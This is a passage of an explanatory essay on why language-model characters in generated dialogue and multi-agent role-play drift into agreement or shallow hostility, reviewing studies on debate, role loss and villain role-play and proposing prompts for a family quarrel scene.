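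The trained agents learned to reach agreements without the knowledge that made agreement easy for the single writer. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to an overly agreeable style rather than better negotiation. (They report that the training also improved goal scores in bargaining, but a table in their appendix shows a fall from 6.0 to 2.7.) The result makes it harder to treat the single writer as an alternative to training. If the examples that developers take from older chat models include single-writer dialogues, the next model could learn to write people who settle too easily.

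### Shared opinions

Two agents with private goals may still be copies of one model, as in Chuang and colleagues' discussion groups, which converged more than the human groups did. Okawa's experiments showed that copies that share a bias can reach a consensus even if none of them influences another. If shared bias were the main reason characters agree, it should be hard to get a model to argue with itself.

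Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tested this with 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They told one agent to support a proposal and the other to oppose it, and a judge model scored how much agreement each message expressed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.84 when both agents were copies of Nvidia's Nemotron, but only 0.12 for two copies of Grok 4.1, even though those copies also shared all their knowledge and opinions.

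When Ko and Geiping gave the agents no side to take, each model settled at a different point on a five-point scale of support. Such a default stance should pull both debaters the same way, so that one changes its position while the other keeps its own. The debates between different models only partly fit this prediction. GPT agents assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes became more supportive, but Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents generally moved closer to neutral whichever side they had, which looks more like compromise. Grok agents stayed strongly supportive throughout.

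It is also unclear which of the model's opinions would make Daniel give in. Training can give a model a view on the death penalty, but not on whether this family should sell this house. The model might have learned a more general view, such as that family matters more than property. That view would favour the line "I just don't want to lose any of you over a house", but it could equally lead Ruth to let her brother stay.

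Copies of one model can also reinforce each other's way of talking. Ko and Geiping cite a 2025 report by Anthropic on conversations between two instances of Claude Opus 4. In more than 90% of them, the instances moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and eventually to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each instance returned a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth. However, the instances had no opposing positions to defend, so their harmony doesn't show that either would have given up a position to agree.

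Using two different models doesn't guarantee disagreement. In *Manufacturing debate*, Richard Coyne (2024) gave ChatGPT and Claude the same warning about an apocalyptic future in which AI systems talk to each other, then copied messages back and forth between them. The models agreed on everything and only added points about caution and legislation. This is one anecdote, and the shared warning gave them little to disagree about. Models from different developers also share habits. Hamilton and Mimno found that four of them kept writing about Elias and lighthouses.

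Coyne then had ChatGPT argue that such conversations are good for society and Claude argue that they are dangerous. He concluded that each just repeated its position, but in the transcript ChatGPT's character makes concessions. It begins by praising the efficiency of AI systems that talk to each other. By its fifth reply, it describes a proposed ban as a commitment to human safety and accepts that precaution may be necessary. Claude's character, who has scowled and slammed a fist on the table, welcomes this as a sign of understanding and demands more. This difference fits Ko and Geiping's finding that some models soften in debate and others don't.

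### Agents that take on each other's roles

Role-playing agents can also stop representing their own side. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 2,500 conversations, most of them between a customer and a seller of hotel rooms, cars or supplies. Each agent had its own goal and couldn't see the other's. In one example, the customer's agent started to write like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. Depending on the model and setting, an agent lost its role this way in 5–70% of completed deals.

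An agent that adopts the seller's point of view stops bargaining for the customer, so role loss can lead to agreement without persuasion. But Shekkizhar and colleagues checked for role loss only in conversations that ended successfully, so their figures can't show whether it makes a deal more likely.

Role loss also occurs when the two speakers are different models. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) paired three models, with one speaker in each pair playing a client seeking help and the other a responder. The table gives the percentage of each pair's 50 conversations in which human annotators found role loss.

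| Model playing the client | Responder: GPT-4o-mini | Responder: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Responder: Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82 | 63 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | 41 | 24 |
| Qwen-Plus | 9 | 33 | 19 |

GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek lost their roles most often when they talked to copies of themselves, but Qwen-Plus lost its role more often with DeepSeek than with a copy of itself. Which model played the client mattered more than whether the two models were the same.

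Luo and Laban then changed the software so that, before each reply, it labelled every earlier message as either the agent's own or its partner's. With these labels, the annotators found no role loss in any of the nine pairings. A judge model still flagged 3–24% of the conversations, but the annotators disagreed. In a similar test by Shekkizhar and colleagues, agents that had to state their role in every reply lost it in only about 9% of conversations. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from confusion over who said what.

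This makes role loss a poor explanation for the siblings' scene. In a one-pass script, every line has a speaker's name on it. When Daniel says "You're right", he is still recognisably Daniel, who stands to lose his home. He also gives in on his second line, whereas the agents in *Echoing* first lost their roles at turn 7.6 on average.

Persona drift usually takes time as well. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. The suspected cause is that the original instructions lose influence as the conversation grows. Drift could therefore matter in a long argument between agents or a novel with many chapters, but a scene of nine lines is probably too short for it.

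### How small concessions add up

Characters might also end up agreeing because a concession is easier to make than to take back. Once Daniel has said "Let's sell", the model continues from a text in which he has agreed. If he refuses again two lines later, he may seem inconsistent unless something new has happened, so a small chance of yielding on each turn can add up over a scene.

If the chance that someone irreversibly yields is p on every turn, the chance that nobody has yielded after n turns is

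P(no concession) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The table is an illustration with invented chances, not an estimate for any model. It shows the percentage of scenes without a concession.

| Chance of yielding per turn | 9 turns | 15 turns | 30 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39 | 21 | 4 |
| 5% | 63 | 46 | 21 |
| 2% | 83 | 74 | 55 |

If the chance of a concession is 10% per turn, only about a fifth of 15-turn scenes would contain no concession. At 2%, about three quarters would contain none. An instruction that made characters only slightly more stubborn on each turn could therefore change the outcome of many scenes.

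Real conversations are less regular than this. One concession can raise the chance of the next, as when Peter gives in because Daniel has just done so. A speaker may also yield for a good reason, or take the concession back when Ruth reveals that she has already spoken to a buyer. A model that plans the ending before writing the first line wouldn't follow the formula at all.

The formula also applies to any event that is hard to undo, such as Daniel walking out for good. If giving in and walking out each had a 5% chance per turn, characters would be equally likely to do either first. If the chances were 8% and 2%, giving in would come first in four out of five scenes where one of the two happened. The accumulation of chances over many turns can explain why a quarrel rarely continues for long, but not why a character is more likely to give in than to leave.

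## Which prompts keep a disagreement going?

Giving characters conflicting goals makes them argue for longer, but the argument can still end in agreement. When three agents planned a group trip, conflicting preferences more than doubled the length of their meetings, yet 94% of the groups reached a consensus. The effect of asking for a bitter mood can wear off within ten turns. Private goals and a ban on giving in affect more directly who yields, although the only evidence for the ban is example dialogues.

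An instruction that changes the characters' tone may not change the outcome. If Daniel smashes a plate and then signs the contract to sell the house, the prompt has made him angrier but no harder to persuade. He could also make everyone tea and quietly refuse to sign, leaving the house unsold. A prompt can also change when the scene stops, so a quarrel that would end in agreement after thirty lines may still be unresolved if the scene ends after nine.

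### Longer meetings, almost the same consensus

*AI Tour Meeting* comes close to a controlled test of the effect of conflicting goals. It compared three kinds of meeting, with 50 of each. In the first, the three agents wanted similar things from a day out. In the second, their preferences partly conflicted, and in the third, at least one agent had to give something up. The model Qwen3.5-9B played all the agents. They discussed and proposed itineraries, and voted on whether to adopt each one, with the majority deciding. A meeting ended when all three said in succession that they were satisfied with the current plan, or after 100 turns.

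| | Similar preferences | Partly conflicting | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns | 10.3 | 12.1 | 25.9 |
| Average number of proposals | 2.3 | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| Meetings that reached consensus | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Average satisfaction (1–10) | 8.9 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| Agents with satisfaction of 4 or lower | 0.7% | 1.3% | 11.3% |

Conflicting preferences left 17 of 150 agents dissatisfied with the final plan, compared with one of 150 when preferences were similar. But only three of the 50 meetings in the last column ended without a consensus. In one meeting, two agents kept rejecting proposals from the third, Elena. One of them, Jisoo, then urged her to wrap up, and she accepted a plan that scored 3 out of 10 for her. Her concession is easier to believe than Daniel's, because she had lost several votes and the others wanted to finish.

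The task itself pushes the agents toward agreement. They share the goal of planning a trip, the meeting can't end early unless everyone is satisfied, and nobody gains by refusing. A family quarrel without these pressures might end in agreement less often.

The choice of model also mattered. In another 50 meetings with partly conflicting preferences, groups played by Qwen3.5-9B always reached a consensus, after 12.8 turns on average. Groups played by gpt-5.4-mini reached one in 80% of the same meetings and took 34.5 turns on average. Changing the model lowered the consensus rate by 20 percentage points, while changing the preferences of Qwen's characters from partly conflicting to conflicting lowered it by only 6. A prompt that keeps one model's characters arguing may have much less effect on another's.

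### A bitter mood that wears off

The simplest request is for a mood, such as "make it tense" or "make her bitter". In *The Drama Machine* (Magee, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a prompt described Jenny, a woman of fifty, as melancholy and occasionally bitter. Jenny talks about her difficult childhood with an interviewer called Sasha. Llama 3 8B, a small chat model, played Jenny, and GPT-4o played Sasha.

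In a scene run by Magee and colleagues, a language model plays Jenny, who first scoffs at a question and rolls her eyes at her mother's submissiveness and her father's bullying. After ten exchanges, she is working on a novel about her family, feels grateful for the chance to share her story and hopes it will spread empathy. Magee and colleagues often saw this redemptive arc when they reran the scene, whatever the model settings. They attribute it to the model's training to be helpful and harmless, but they did not test a base model.

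Jenny had little to be bitter about in the interview itself, because Sasha was friendly and wanted nothing that Jenny would lose by giving. The prompt specified bitterness but gave her no opponent, which may be why the bitterness faded. Telling the model to "add tension" between the siblings has the same weakness, because the model can write a slammed door in line 2 and still have everyone embrace in line 9.

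An instruction about mood can also fail when the story already contains plenty of conflict. When Li and colleagues told the final OLMo model to keep the original's tone, it still wrote far fewer angry sentences than the human authors had.

### Sides and stakes

Assigning each character a side sets their starting positions but doesn't guarantee that they will keep disagreeing. In Ko and Geiping's debates, copies of Grok kept to their assigned sides, while copies of Nemotron mostly came to agree. An assigned side also doesn't include a reason for holding it. "Daniel opposes the sale" gives the model less material for an argument than "Daniel has nowhere else to live".

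Stakes can encourage agreement as easily as conflict. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, had groups of 36 agents choose between red and blue for up to 50 rounds. In most games, half the agents preferred red and half preferred blue. If all 36 chose the same colour, those who preferred it earned £0.20 and the rest £0.15. If they failed to agree, nobody earned anything.

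Six open models reached a consensus in 165 of 2,160 games, or 7.6%. ChatGPT 5.6-sol did so in 129 of 180, or 72%. Letting agents send messages to the whole group helped the open models most, but ChatGPT's agents could never do this. In similar experiments, groups of people succeeded in 18–95% of games, depending on the conditions. Jones and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the models to stubbornness, and ChatGPT was the least stubborn. They measure stubbornness by how long an agent keeps its preferred colour when most of its neighbours have chosen the other.

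The open models' low rate shows that groups of chat models don't always drift into consensus, but it doesn't show that they hold firm convictions. Each agent saw only the choices of the agents it was linked to, and 36 agents can fail to agree because they can't coordinate. When messages reached everyone, two of the open models matched or beat human groups. Choosing a colour is also very different from writing a quarrel. And because every game had competing payoffs, the experiment can't show how the stakes affected the results.

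Under these payoffs, an agent that preferred blue was still better off with red than with no agreement, so it had a good reason to yield. The siblings' stakes are less even. As long as nobody sells the house, Daniel keeps his home while Ruth's debts grow. If either of them has to compromise, it should probably be Ruth, yet in the harmonious draft Daniel gives in first. A prompt that states what each sibling loses if the meeting fails would make this imbalance clear. If the bank were about to seize the house, all four would have a reason to settle, and a quick agreement would be believable.

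### Who knows what

Keeping goals private seems to have a larger effect than conflicting goals had in the trip-planning meetings. In Zhou and colleagues' study, separate agents that were each given only their own goal made far fewer deals than a single writer given both goals, though the two setups also had different instructions about leaving.

In a one-pass prompt, the model writes every character's lines with access to all of their secrets. If the prompt says that Ruth has already found a buyer, Daniel may start to suspect her for no reason. Stating who knows each fact helps, but separate agents are safer because Daniel's agent can't use information it never received.

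The number of people who hear each message may matter too. Jones and colleagues also arranged their agents in nine groups of four, with few links between the groups. Without messages, ChatGPT 5.6-sol never reached a consensus in this arrangement, though it often did in others. A writer could similarly have the siblings talk in pairs before they all meet. Ruth and Nora might then arrive with a plan that Daniel has never heard, and he would have less chance to soften toward it.

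### Does a disagreeable personality help?

A prompt can also give a character a quarrelsome personality. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues compared 248 disputes between people with 1,000 disputes between chat models. In the disputes, a buyer who ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew believes the seller sent the wrong one. The two argue about a refund, their negative reviews of each other and who should apologise.

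The researchers described each agent's personality with 15 adjectives, three for each of the Big Five traits, and added "very" or "a bit" to adjust their strength. GPT-4o mini played both sides in 500 disputes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 250 each. A language model then sorted the speakers' statements into types, such as proposals, concessions, facts and threats.

More agreeable agents had lower final scores in the bargaining, meaning they obtained less of what they wanted. The regression coefficients for agreeableness were −4.48 for Gemini, −4.38 for GPT-4o mini and −2.50 for Claude. In the human disputes, no personality trait had a significant effect on the score. Agreeable agents played by Claude and GPT-4o mini were also less likely to turn hostile when their opponent had not been hostile.

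Different goals may explain part of the effect on scores. Kwon and colleagues also made the apology more important to agreeable agents, based on a pattern in the human data, so an agreeable agent could score lower because the adjectives made it softer or because it wanted something harder to get. A writer who makes Daniel "very stubborn" without changing what he wants relies on the adjectives alone.

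Personality had little effect on how often the speakers made each type of statement. Each range in the table covers five groups of speakers, each group scoring high on a different trait. The figures are concessions as a percentage of each group's statements.

| Speakers | Concessions (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 8.5–9.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.5–12.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.0–15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.2–16.4 |

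All three models conceded more than people did, whichever trait was high. The table has no separate row for disagreeable speakers, but in the regressions, agreeableness had no significant link to the overall share of cooperative or competitive statements for any of the models. Kwon and colleagues also observed that the models conceded earlier than people and kept conceding throughout, while people tended to establish the facts first.

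More concessions didn't always mean less hostility. GPT-4o mini had the highest share of concessions in the table, but it also turned hostile more readily than people did. Claude rarely turned hostile. A user who judged only by the anger in the dialogue might think GPT-4o mini's characters were less likely to concede than Claude's.

These are older models, and the researchers varied the prompt as little as possible, so a fuller description of a stubborn person might work better. It could also include how the character behaves under pressure. For example, "Daniel answers every offer with a question about where he will live" gives the model more direct guidance for his next line than "Daniel is disagreeable" does.

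### Moderators and peacemakers

Other characters in a scene can push the speakers toward agreement. In its second experiment, *The Social Laboratory* had two agents debate 100 topics from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. Both agents were copies of gpt-oss-20B, told to be contrarian and to persuade the other. A third agent moderated, either neutrally or as a "Consensus Builder" that looked for common ground.

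With the neutral moderator, the similarity between the debaters' final positions varied widely, and many debates had similarity scores between 0.3 and 0.7. With the Consensus Builder, fewer debates scored below 0.7, and scores between 0.8 and 0.95 were the most common. The debaters' instructions were the same in both conditions, and their self-reported confidence averaged about 0.78 out of 1 with either moderator. A consensus-building moderator can apparently change a debate even when the debaters are instructed to be contrary.

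The contrarian instructions may have prevented consensus, but a comparison with the first experiment can't separate their effect from that of the model. The agents in the first experiment, an analyst and an ethicist, averaged 0.88 or higher under a neutral moderator, but they were played by a different model, Llama-3.2-3B.

A moderator could also raise these similarity scores just by getting both debaters to use the same vocabulary. A pair of dialogues in *CC-Mediation* shows how this could happen. Ryan, from Cyprus, thinks heavy drinkers make lively neighbours, and Mia, from Singapore, thinks they are immature and irresponsible. Without a mediator, Mia is just as opposed at the end and says a curt goodbye. In the other version, a mediator asks what makes a good neighbour. Both then talk about a friendly atmosphere, balance and respect, but in her last message Mia still says that heavy drinking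 disrupts that balance.

The mediator has made the conversation warmer without making Mia yield. A similarity score would probably rise, since she and Ryan now share several phrases, while a rating of her stance would hardly change. The researchers would need to ask each debater for a rating before and after, as Chuang and colleagues did, to learn whether the Consensus Builder changed the debaters' stances or only made their wording more similar.

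A model that writes a whole scene can also make one of the characters a peacemaker. In one of the trip-planning meetings, after the group had twice rejected Noah's proposal, Leila offered a plan that included his wishes. Lily closed Penzo and colleagues' climate discussion with a call to work together. If the siblings keep making up, the user could check whether Nora has become the family's mediator and, if so, give her a motive to take sides.

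### Forbidding surrender

*CC-Mediation* makes the clearest attempt to control who yields. Its prompt gives each speaker a cultural value, such as making one's parents proud, that must never change during the conversation. It also forbids concessions such as "You've convinced me" and "I see your point now". A speaker under pressure may change the subject but must keep their position.

A separate instruction controls when the quarrel starts. The two speakers first discuss something harmless, such as a present for a friend. At a chosen turn, one of them is told to bring up the disagreement over values and given a style of conflict to use. The conversation's history omits this instruction, so later turns contain the argument without it.

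In one example, Ali and Adam are choosing a present for Sarah, who has got into medical school. Ali believes that everyone should want to make their parents proud, while Adam says that doesn't motivate him. Without a mediator, they settle on a gift basket, and Adam suggests that they agree to disagree about the rest. Ali says twice that his view applies to everyone, and neither speaker changes his mind.

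The researchers chose these examples to illustrate good mediation, and the ban applied to the speakers in them. The examples therefore show that a model can write characters who hold their positions for ten turns, but not how many characters would have given in without the ban.

The ban suggests that the researchers expected characters to give in, or had already seen them do so in earlier drafts, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens. The benchmark tests whether a mediator can improve a conflict, so the conflict has to last until the mediator arrives. Even if characters gave in early only occasionally, the researchers would have reason to ban it, because it would spoil those test dialogues.

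The list of banned phrases is also less useful than the rule about positions, because it allows some concessions and can exclude lines that acknowledge an argument without accepting its conclusion. Daniel could obey the ban and still say, "Fine, call the agent." In the version with a mediator, Ryan tells Mia that he sees her point, which is very close to a forbidden phrase, and then continues to argue that there is room for fun.

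In fiction, an absolute rule against changing a character's mind also forbids changes that the scene justifies. If Ruth offers to buy Daniel a flat, he shouldn't have to refuse just to comply with the prompt. For a story, it is better to tell the model what would change his mind than to say that nothing will.

### An inner voice

Magee and colleagues tried another way to keep Jenny from softening, which was to give her an inner voice. They called it a Superego, after Freud's term for the part of the mind that judges and restrains. A second model instance, Cleo, rewrote each of Sasha's questions before Jenny received it and commented on Jenny's draft replies before Sasha saw them.

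This changed the interview. When Sasha asked about Jenny's lemon bars, Cleo told Jenny that Sasha was looking for weaknesses to exploit. Jenny replied that baking was just a hobby and said the conversation was over. Sasha kept trying to reassure her and eventually left the room. In her closing notes, Jenny called herself a fortress.

Cleo gave Jenny a reason to refuse, which her bitter mood had not, by convincing her that Sasha was manipulating her. The finished script leaves out Cleo's messages, so a reader sees only a polite question about baking and a furious answer. A writer using this method would need to show some of Jenny's suspicion, or her hostility would seem as unmotivated as Daniel's surrender.

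An inner voice doesn't always increase conflict. In the study's second scene, a detective questions Timothy, a rebellious young man. Without the inner voice, he dodged her questions and accused her of lying. With it, he drafted an indignant reply, the voice advised him to tone it down, and he told the detective that he respected what she was doing. He later agreed to help her get people to safety, though he still wanted to know what she was hiding. In another run, the voice warned him against her. The comparison is also loose, because another model invented the plot as it went along and the two versions had different events.

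Claude, acting as a theatre critic, gave both characters higher scores with the inner voice. Jenny's score for adapting to her circumstances rose from 5 to 8 out of 10, even though her interview had collapsed. Claude praised the higher-scoring version of Jenny for working her past into her creative writing, which sounds more like the interview without Cleo. Such scores don't show whether a disagreement lasts. Magee and colleagues call their work exploratory and say a more elaborate character prompt might have had the same effect.

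The two scenes suggest that what the inner voice says matters more than whether the character has one. If Daniel's inner voice tells him to be reasonable, he may give in sooner. If it reminds him before each line that he will be homeless in a month, he has the same reason to hold out at the end of the scene as he had at the start. Such reminders could also help prevent persona drift in long conversations.

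### Stopping before the agreement

A writer can also end the scene while the characters still disagree. This probably matters, because an instruction to conclude the story reduced the anger in stories by OLMo's base model. A ten-turn limit would also have cut off many of the trip-planning meetings with conflicting preferences before the group agreed.

A limit on the number of rounds has to come early enough to preserve disagreement. Extending the debates between the analyst and the ethicist from three rounds to seven raised their average similarity only from 0.880 to 0.892, so they had reached most of their agreement by the third round. In a debate about whether to abolish the agency that runs American airport security, the similarity was 0.72 after one round, 0.95 after two and 1.00 after three, so stopping after the third round would have preserved no disagreement.

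Asking for an open ending also doesn't make the characters less willing to yield. If Daniel is about to give in on line 10, stopping at line 9 only hides the problem. The instruction works best when the prompt also gives him a reason to hold out.

A user can also ask for several versions of the scene at once. Zhang and colleagues propose asking a model for a set of responses with a probability for each. Daniel might walk out in one of them, and the user could choose that version. But the method aims at variety, and five scenes can differ in setting, jokes and weather while all ending in a reconciliation. A user who wants different outcomes would do better to ask for them explicitly, for example by requiring that a different sibling gets their way in each version.

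### Four prompts for the siblings

The prompts below apply these ideas to the siblings' scene. They are untested, and the effects described are inferred from the evidence. Each step adds to the one before it.

The first prompt asks only for a mood:

> Write a scene in which four siblings, Ruth, Nora, Peter and Daniel, meet to decide whether to sell their late mother's house. Add tension.

This should change the tone. Ruth might snap at Daniel, and someone might bring up the funeral. But the model still has no information about why Daniel would refuse to sell, so he can give in as easily as before, perhaps after an outburst. The tension may also consist of insults that have little to do with the house.

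The second prompt removes "Add tension" and gives the siblings goals and something to lose:

> Ruth has debts and needs her share by the end of the month. Nora lives abroad, wants her share too and refuses to discuss why she missed the funeral. Peter wants to keep the house and rent it out. Daniel gave up his job to nurse their mother there and has nowhere else to live. If they can't agree, nothing is sold and Daniel stays.

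Daniel now has a reason to hold out, and the last sentence establishes that a failed meeting suits him. This puts the pressure on Ruth, who should have to offer him something or threaten him. Peter's plan also conflicts with Daniel's, because Peter can't let the house to tenants while his brother lives there, which makes it harder for the four to split neatly into two camps. The tone could stay polite. As in the trip-planning meetings, the argument should last longer, but the siblings may still reach an agreement that leaves one of them miserable.

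The third prompt adds secrets:

> Ruth has already accepted a deposit from a buyer. Daniel has a letter in which their mother promised him the house, but he suspects it has no legal force. Neither has told the others. Nobody may react to a fact before they learn it in the scene.

The secrets should change the order of events. Ruth can't explain why she is in such a hurry, so her arguments will sound weaker than they are, and Daniel may hint at the letter without producing it. When either secret comes out, the others have a new reason to be angry or to change their minds. The prompt's final sentence is meant to stop the model from using both secrets to settle the disagreement. If that fails, the user could run each sibling as a separate agent and mention the deposit only in Ruth's prompt and the letter only in Daniel's.

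The fourth prompt sets the conditions for giving in and leaves the ending open:

> Daniel will agree to sell only if the others guarantee him somewhere to live. The others may change their minds only because of something they learn in the scene. Anyone may change the subject or leave the room without giving up their position. End the scene just after Ruth sees the letter, before anyone decides what to do about the house.

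The first three sentences affect who yields. Daniel can still change his mind, but line 6 of the harmonious draft would break the rules because nobody has offered him a home. The quarrel can also pause without anyone giving in, such as when Peter goes out to check the roof. The last sentence affects only where the scene stops, by giving the model a specific event to end on. The model could more easily satisfy "Leave the ending open" with a vague line about the siblings having a lot to think about.

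To find out whether the prompts work, a user could generate 50 scenes with each and record how many lines contain an insult or a threat, whether Daniel agrees to sell, and, if he does, whether anyone has offered him a home first. If the first prompt raises only the number of insults, it has changed only the tone. If Daniel agrees less often under the second or third, the goals or secrets have made him harder to persuade. If he agrees just as often but has usually been offered a home first, the scenes have become more believable but no less harmonious.

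The fourth prompt needs one more check because the ending it specifies rules out an agreement. The user could give each finished scene back to the model without the instruction about the ending and ask for twenty more lines. If Daniel gives in without an offer early in the new lines, the prompt has only delayed the agreement.

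## Why does requested conflict often turn into shallow hostility?

When asked for conflict, models probably write shallow hostility because an insult takes one line, while a scheme needs a character who pursues a selfish aim through the whole scene. Chat models play selfish and malicious characters less faithfully than good ones, and in one OLMo model the gap widened during preference optimisation. Characters can also sound angry and still agree. In simulated disputes over an online purchase, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's characters sounded angrier than any other model's, yet almost never walked away without a deal.

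A model asked for a more hostile version of the siblings' scene can have Daniel smash a plate and still sign. A version with more substantial conflict doesn't need shouting. Ruth, Nora and Peter can all be polite while wanting something that would make Daniel lose his home. Ruth offers to help him look for a flat and doesn't mention that she has already taken a deposit from a buyer. Nora asks how he is sleeping, hoping he will admit that the house is too much for him. Peter brings up a loan that Daniel never repaid.

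The quiet version is harder to write because Ruth's kindness has to serve an aim that Daniel doesn't know about but the reader can guess, and she mustn't accidentally reveal it later. Unless the prompt supplies these aims and secrets, the model also has to invent them.

### How well do chat models play villains?

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested 18 versions of leading chat models on characters from fiction. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the characters into four moral levels, and the researchers chose 200 from each level, in 325 scenes. The prompt told the model that it was an expert actor and gave it the character's name, a profile and the start of the scene. Language models then compared the performance with the profile and gave each inconsistency a severity from 1 to 5. The score for a character was

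S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × Dₘ + 0.15 × T

D is the sum of the severities, Dₘ is the highest severity, and T is the number of times the character speaks. A villain who speaks ten times and has two lapses, with severities of 4 and 3, scores 5 − 3.5 − 0.4 + 1.5 = 2.6, which is about the average for villains.

| Level | Characters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
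| 2 | Well-meaning people with flaws or questionable methods | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists, who put their own interests first but aren't necessarily malicious | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villains who set out to do harm, such as the boy king Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

Nearly three quarters of the fall occurs between levels 2 and 3. Going from selfish characters to malicious ones lowers the score by only another 0.09 points. This matters for ordinary quarrels, which rarely include a villain but usually include someone who puts their own interests first. Ruth and Nora would probably be at level 2 or 3, depending on how selfishly they behave.

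The pattern was the same whether the prompt said "you are" or "you are playing" the character. Letting the model reason before it answered didn't help with villains either. Across seven models that can run with or without reasoning, the average villain score was 2.59 without it and 2.57 with it.

The scoring formula may account for part of the gap between paragons and villains. Yi and colleagues reward each extra turn because longer dialogues leave more room for mistakes, but four extra turns add 0.6 points, which is as large as the gap. If villains spoke less often than paragons, they would score lower for that reason alone. The study also didn't have people check the language models' ratings.

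### Schemers who shout

Yi and colleagues calculated the average penalty for characters with each personality trait. Among the villains' negative traits, the penalty was highest for hypocrisy (3.55), deceitfulness (3.54) and selfishness (3.52), and somewhat lower for cruelty and arrogance (both 3.33). Models therefore seem to portray open cruelty slightly better than deceit.

The figures for loyalty complicate this. Loyal villains had an average penalty of 3.74, higher than deceitful ones, though there were only 23. Even loyal moral paragons had a penalty of 3.43, slightly more than manipulative villains (3.39). Safety training gives a model no obvious reason to avoid loyalty. Perhaps loyalty and deceit are both hard to portray because they only show in what a character does over time.

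Among individual characters, violent villains aren't consistently easier to portray than scheming ones either. Francis Begbie, a violent, impulsive character in *Trainspotting*, had one of the lowest penalties of any villain, at 1.29. Roger of Conté, a deceitful, ambitious character in a fantasy novel, had one of the highest, at 3.84. But the highest penalty of all, 3.88, was for John Beecham in *The Alienist*, whose profile describes him as violent, paranoid and withdrawn and doesn't mention scheming.

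One scene illustrates shallow hostility. Maeve, a manipulative queen, wants to enter the tower of Erawan, a suspicious and calculating king. In the original story, she changes shape to try to seduce him, and he refuses. GLM-4.6 wrote a battle of wits in which she probes for weaknesses with calculated smiles and he parries. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning switched on, wrote a shouting match in which Maeve calls Erawan an "arrogant fool" and he shoves her and threatens to send her back in pieces. The raters deducted 16 points from Claude's version and 8 from GLM's.

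Claude's Maeve also tells Erawan where to find a key and gets little in return. The scene is louder than the original, but she still gives up something valuable, as Daniel does when he smashes a plate and then signs. Yi and colleagues describe this retreat into simple aggression as common but don't count how often it happens.

### Does safety training explain it?

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful and might also discourage them from writing convincing liars. As evidence, they compare the models' ranking for villains with their ranking on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The table shows six of the 18 entries. Several models can share a rank on Arena.

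| Model | Score for villains | Rank for villains | Rank on Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 2.96 | 1 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.75 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.56 | 10 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning | 2.53 | 14 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.41 | 17 | 36 |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.33 | 18 | 10 |

The ranking shows that a popular chatbot isn't necessarily good at playing villains. It is weak evidence about safety training, which Yi and colleagues did not measure. They single out the Claude models as strongly safety-trained, but Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 ranked below all of them. Claude's scores also don't fall unusually far from paragons to villains. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1 lost 0.75 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 0.64, while Grok 4 Fast lost 0.72 and Qwen3-Max lost 0.71. These were leading models in 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

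Two other explanations would fit the same scores. Scheming may be harder to write than kindness, however a model is trained. Or the language models that rate the scenes may give decent characters higher scores, or mistake a clever lie for out-of-character kindness. If Maeve had given Erawan a false location for the key, a rater that missed the lie might have marked her down for being generous.

The best way to separate these explanations is to test the same model before and after a stage of training, with the same judge and the same kinds of character. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this with OLMo-3.1-32B in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They wrote profiles for 211 characters, split almost equally between moral and immoral. In each scene, three characters talked for 18 turns, and GPT-4o scored the result. A scene counted as immoral if at least two of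 its characters were. The table compares the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the one after direct preference optimisation (DPO).

| Score | SFT, moral | SFT, immoral | DPO, moral | DPO, immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the character | 15.9 | 13.4 | 16.7 | 7.0 |
| Humanlike behaviour | 10.8 | 6.0 | 13.5 | 6.3 |
| Quality of the story | 32.5 | 26.7 | 46.1 | 40.0 |
| Average | 19.7 | 15.4 | 25.4 | 17.8 |

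DPO improved the stories in both groups, but fidelity to immoral characters fell by almost half. The difficulty of writing villains and a fixed preference in GPT-4o can't easily explain this drop, because neither changed with the training. OLMo's continuations of StoryStar's amateur stories also lost the most anger at this stage.

This is the strongest evidence that training affects how models play villains, but it doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. DPO trains a model on many preferences at once, and training it towards pleasant or conventional stories could have the same effect as training it against deceit. The average gap was already 4.5 points before DPO and rose to 7.6 afterwards. Since Jun and colleagues didn't test the base model, the earlier gap could come from SFT, pretraining or the difficulty of the characters. They acknowledge that profiles full of manipulation and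 harm may be harder to play regardless of training.

The gap between moral and immoral scenes appeared in all five open chat models tested. It was largest for DeepSeek-V3.2, which averaged 44.8 for moral scenes and 35.6 for immoral ones. It made little difference whether the characters came from well-known films and series or were newly invented, so ignorance of particular villains is not the main problem.

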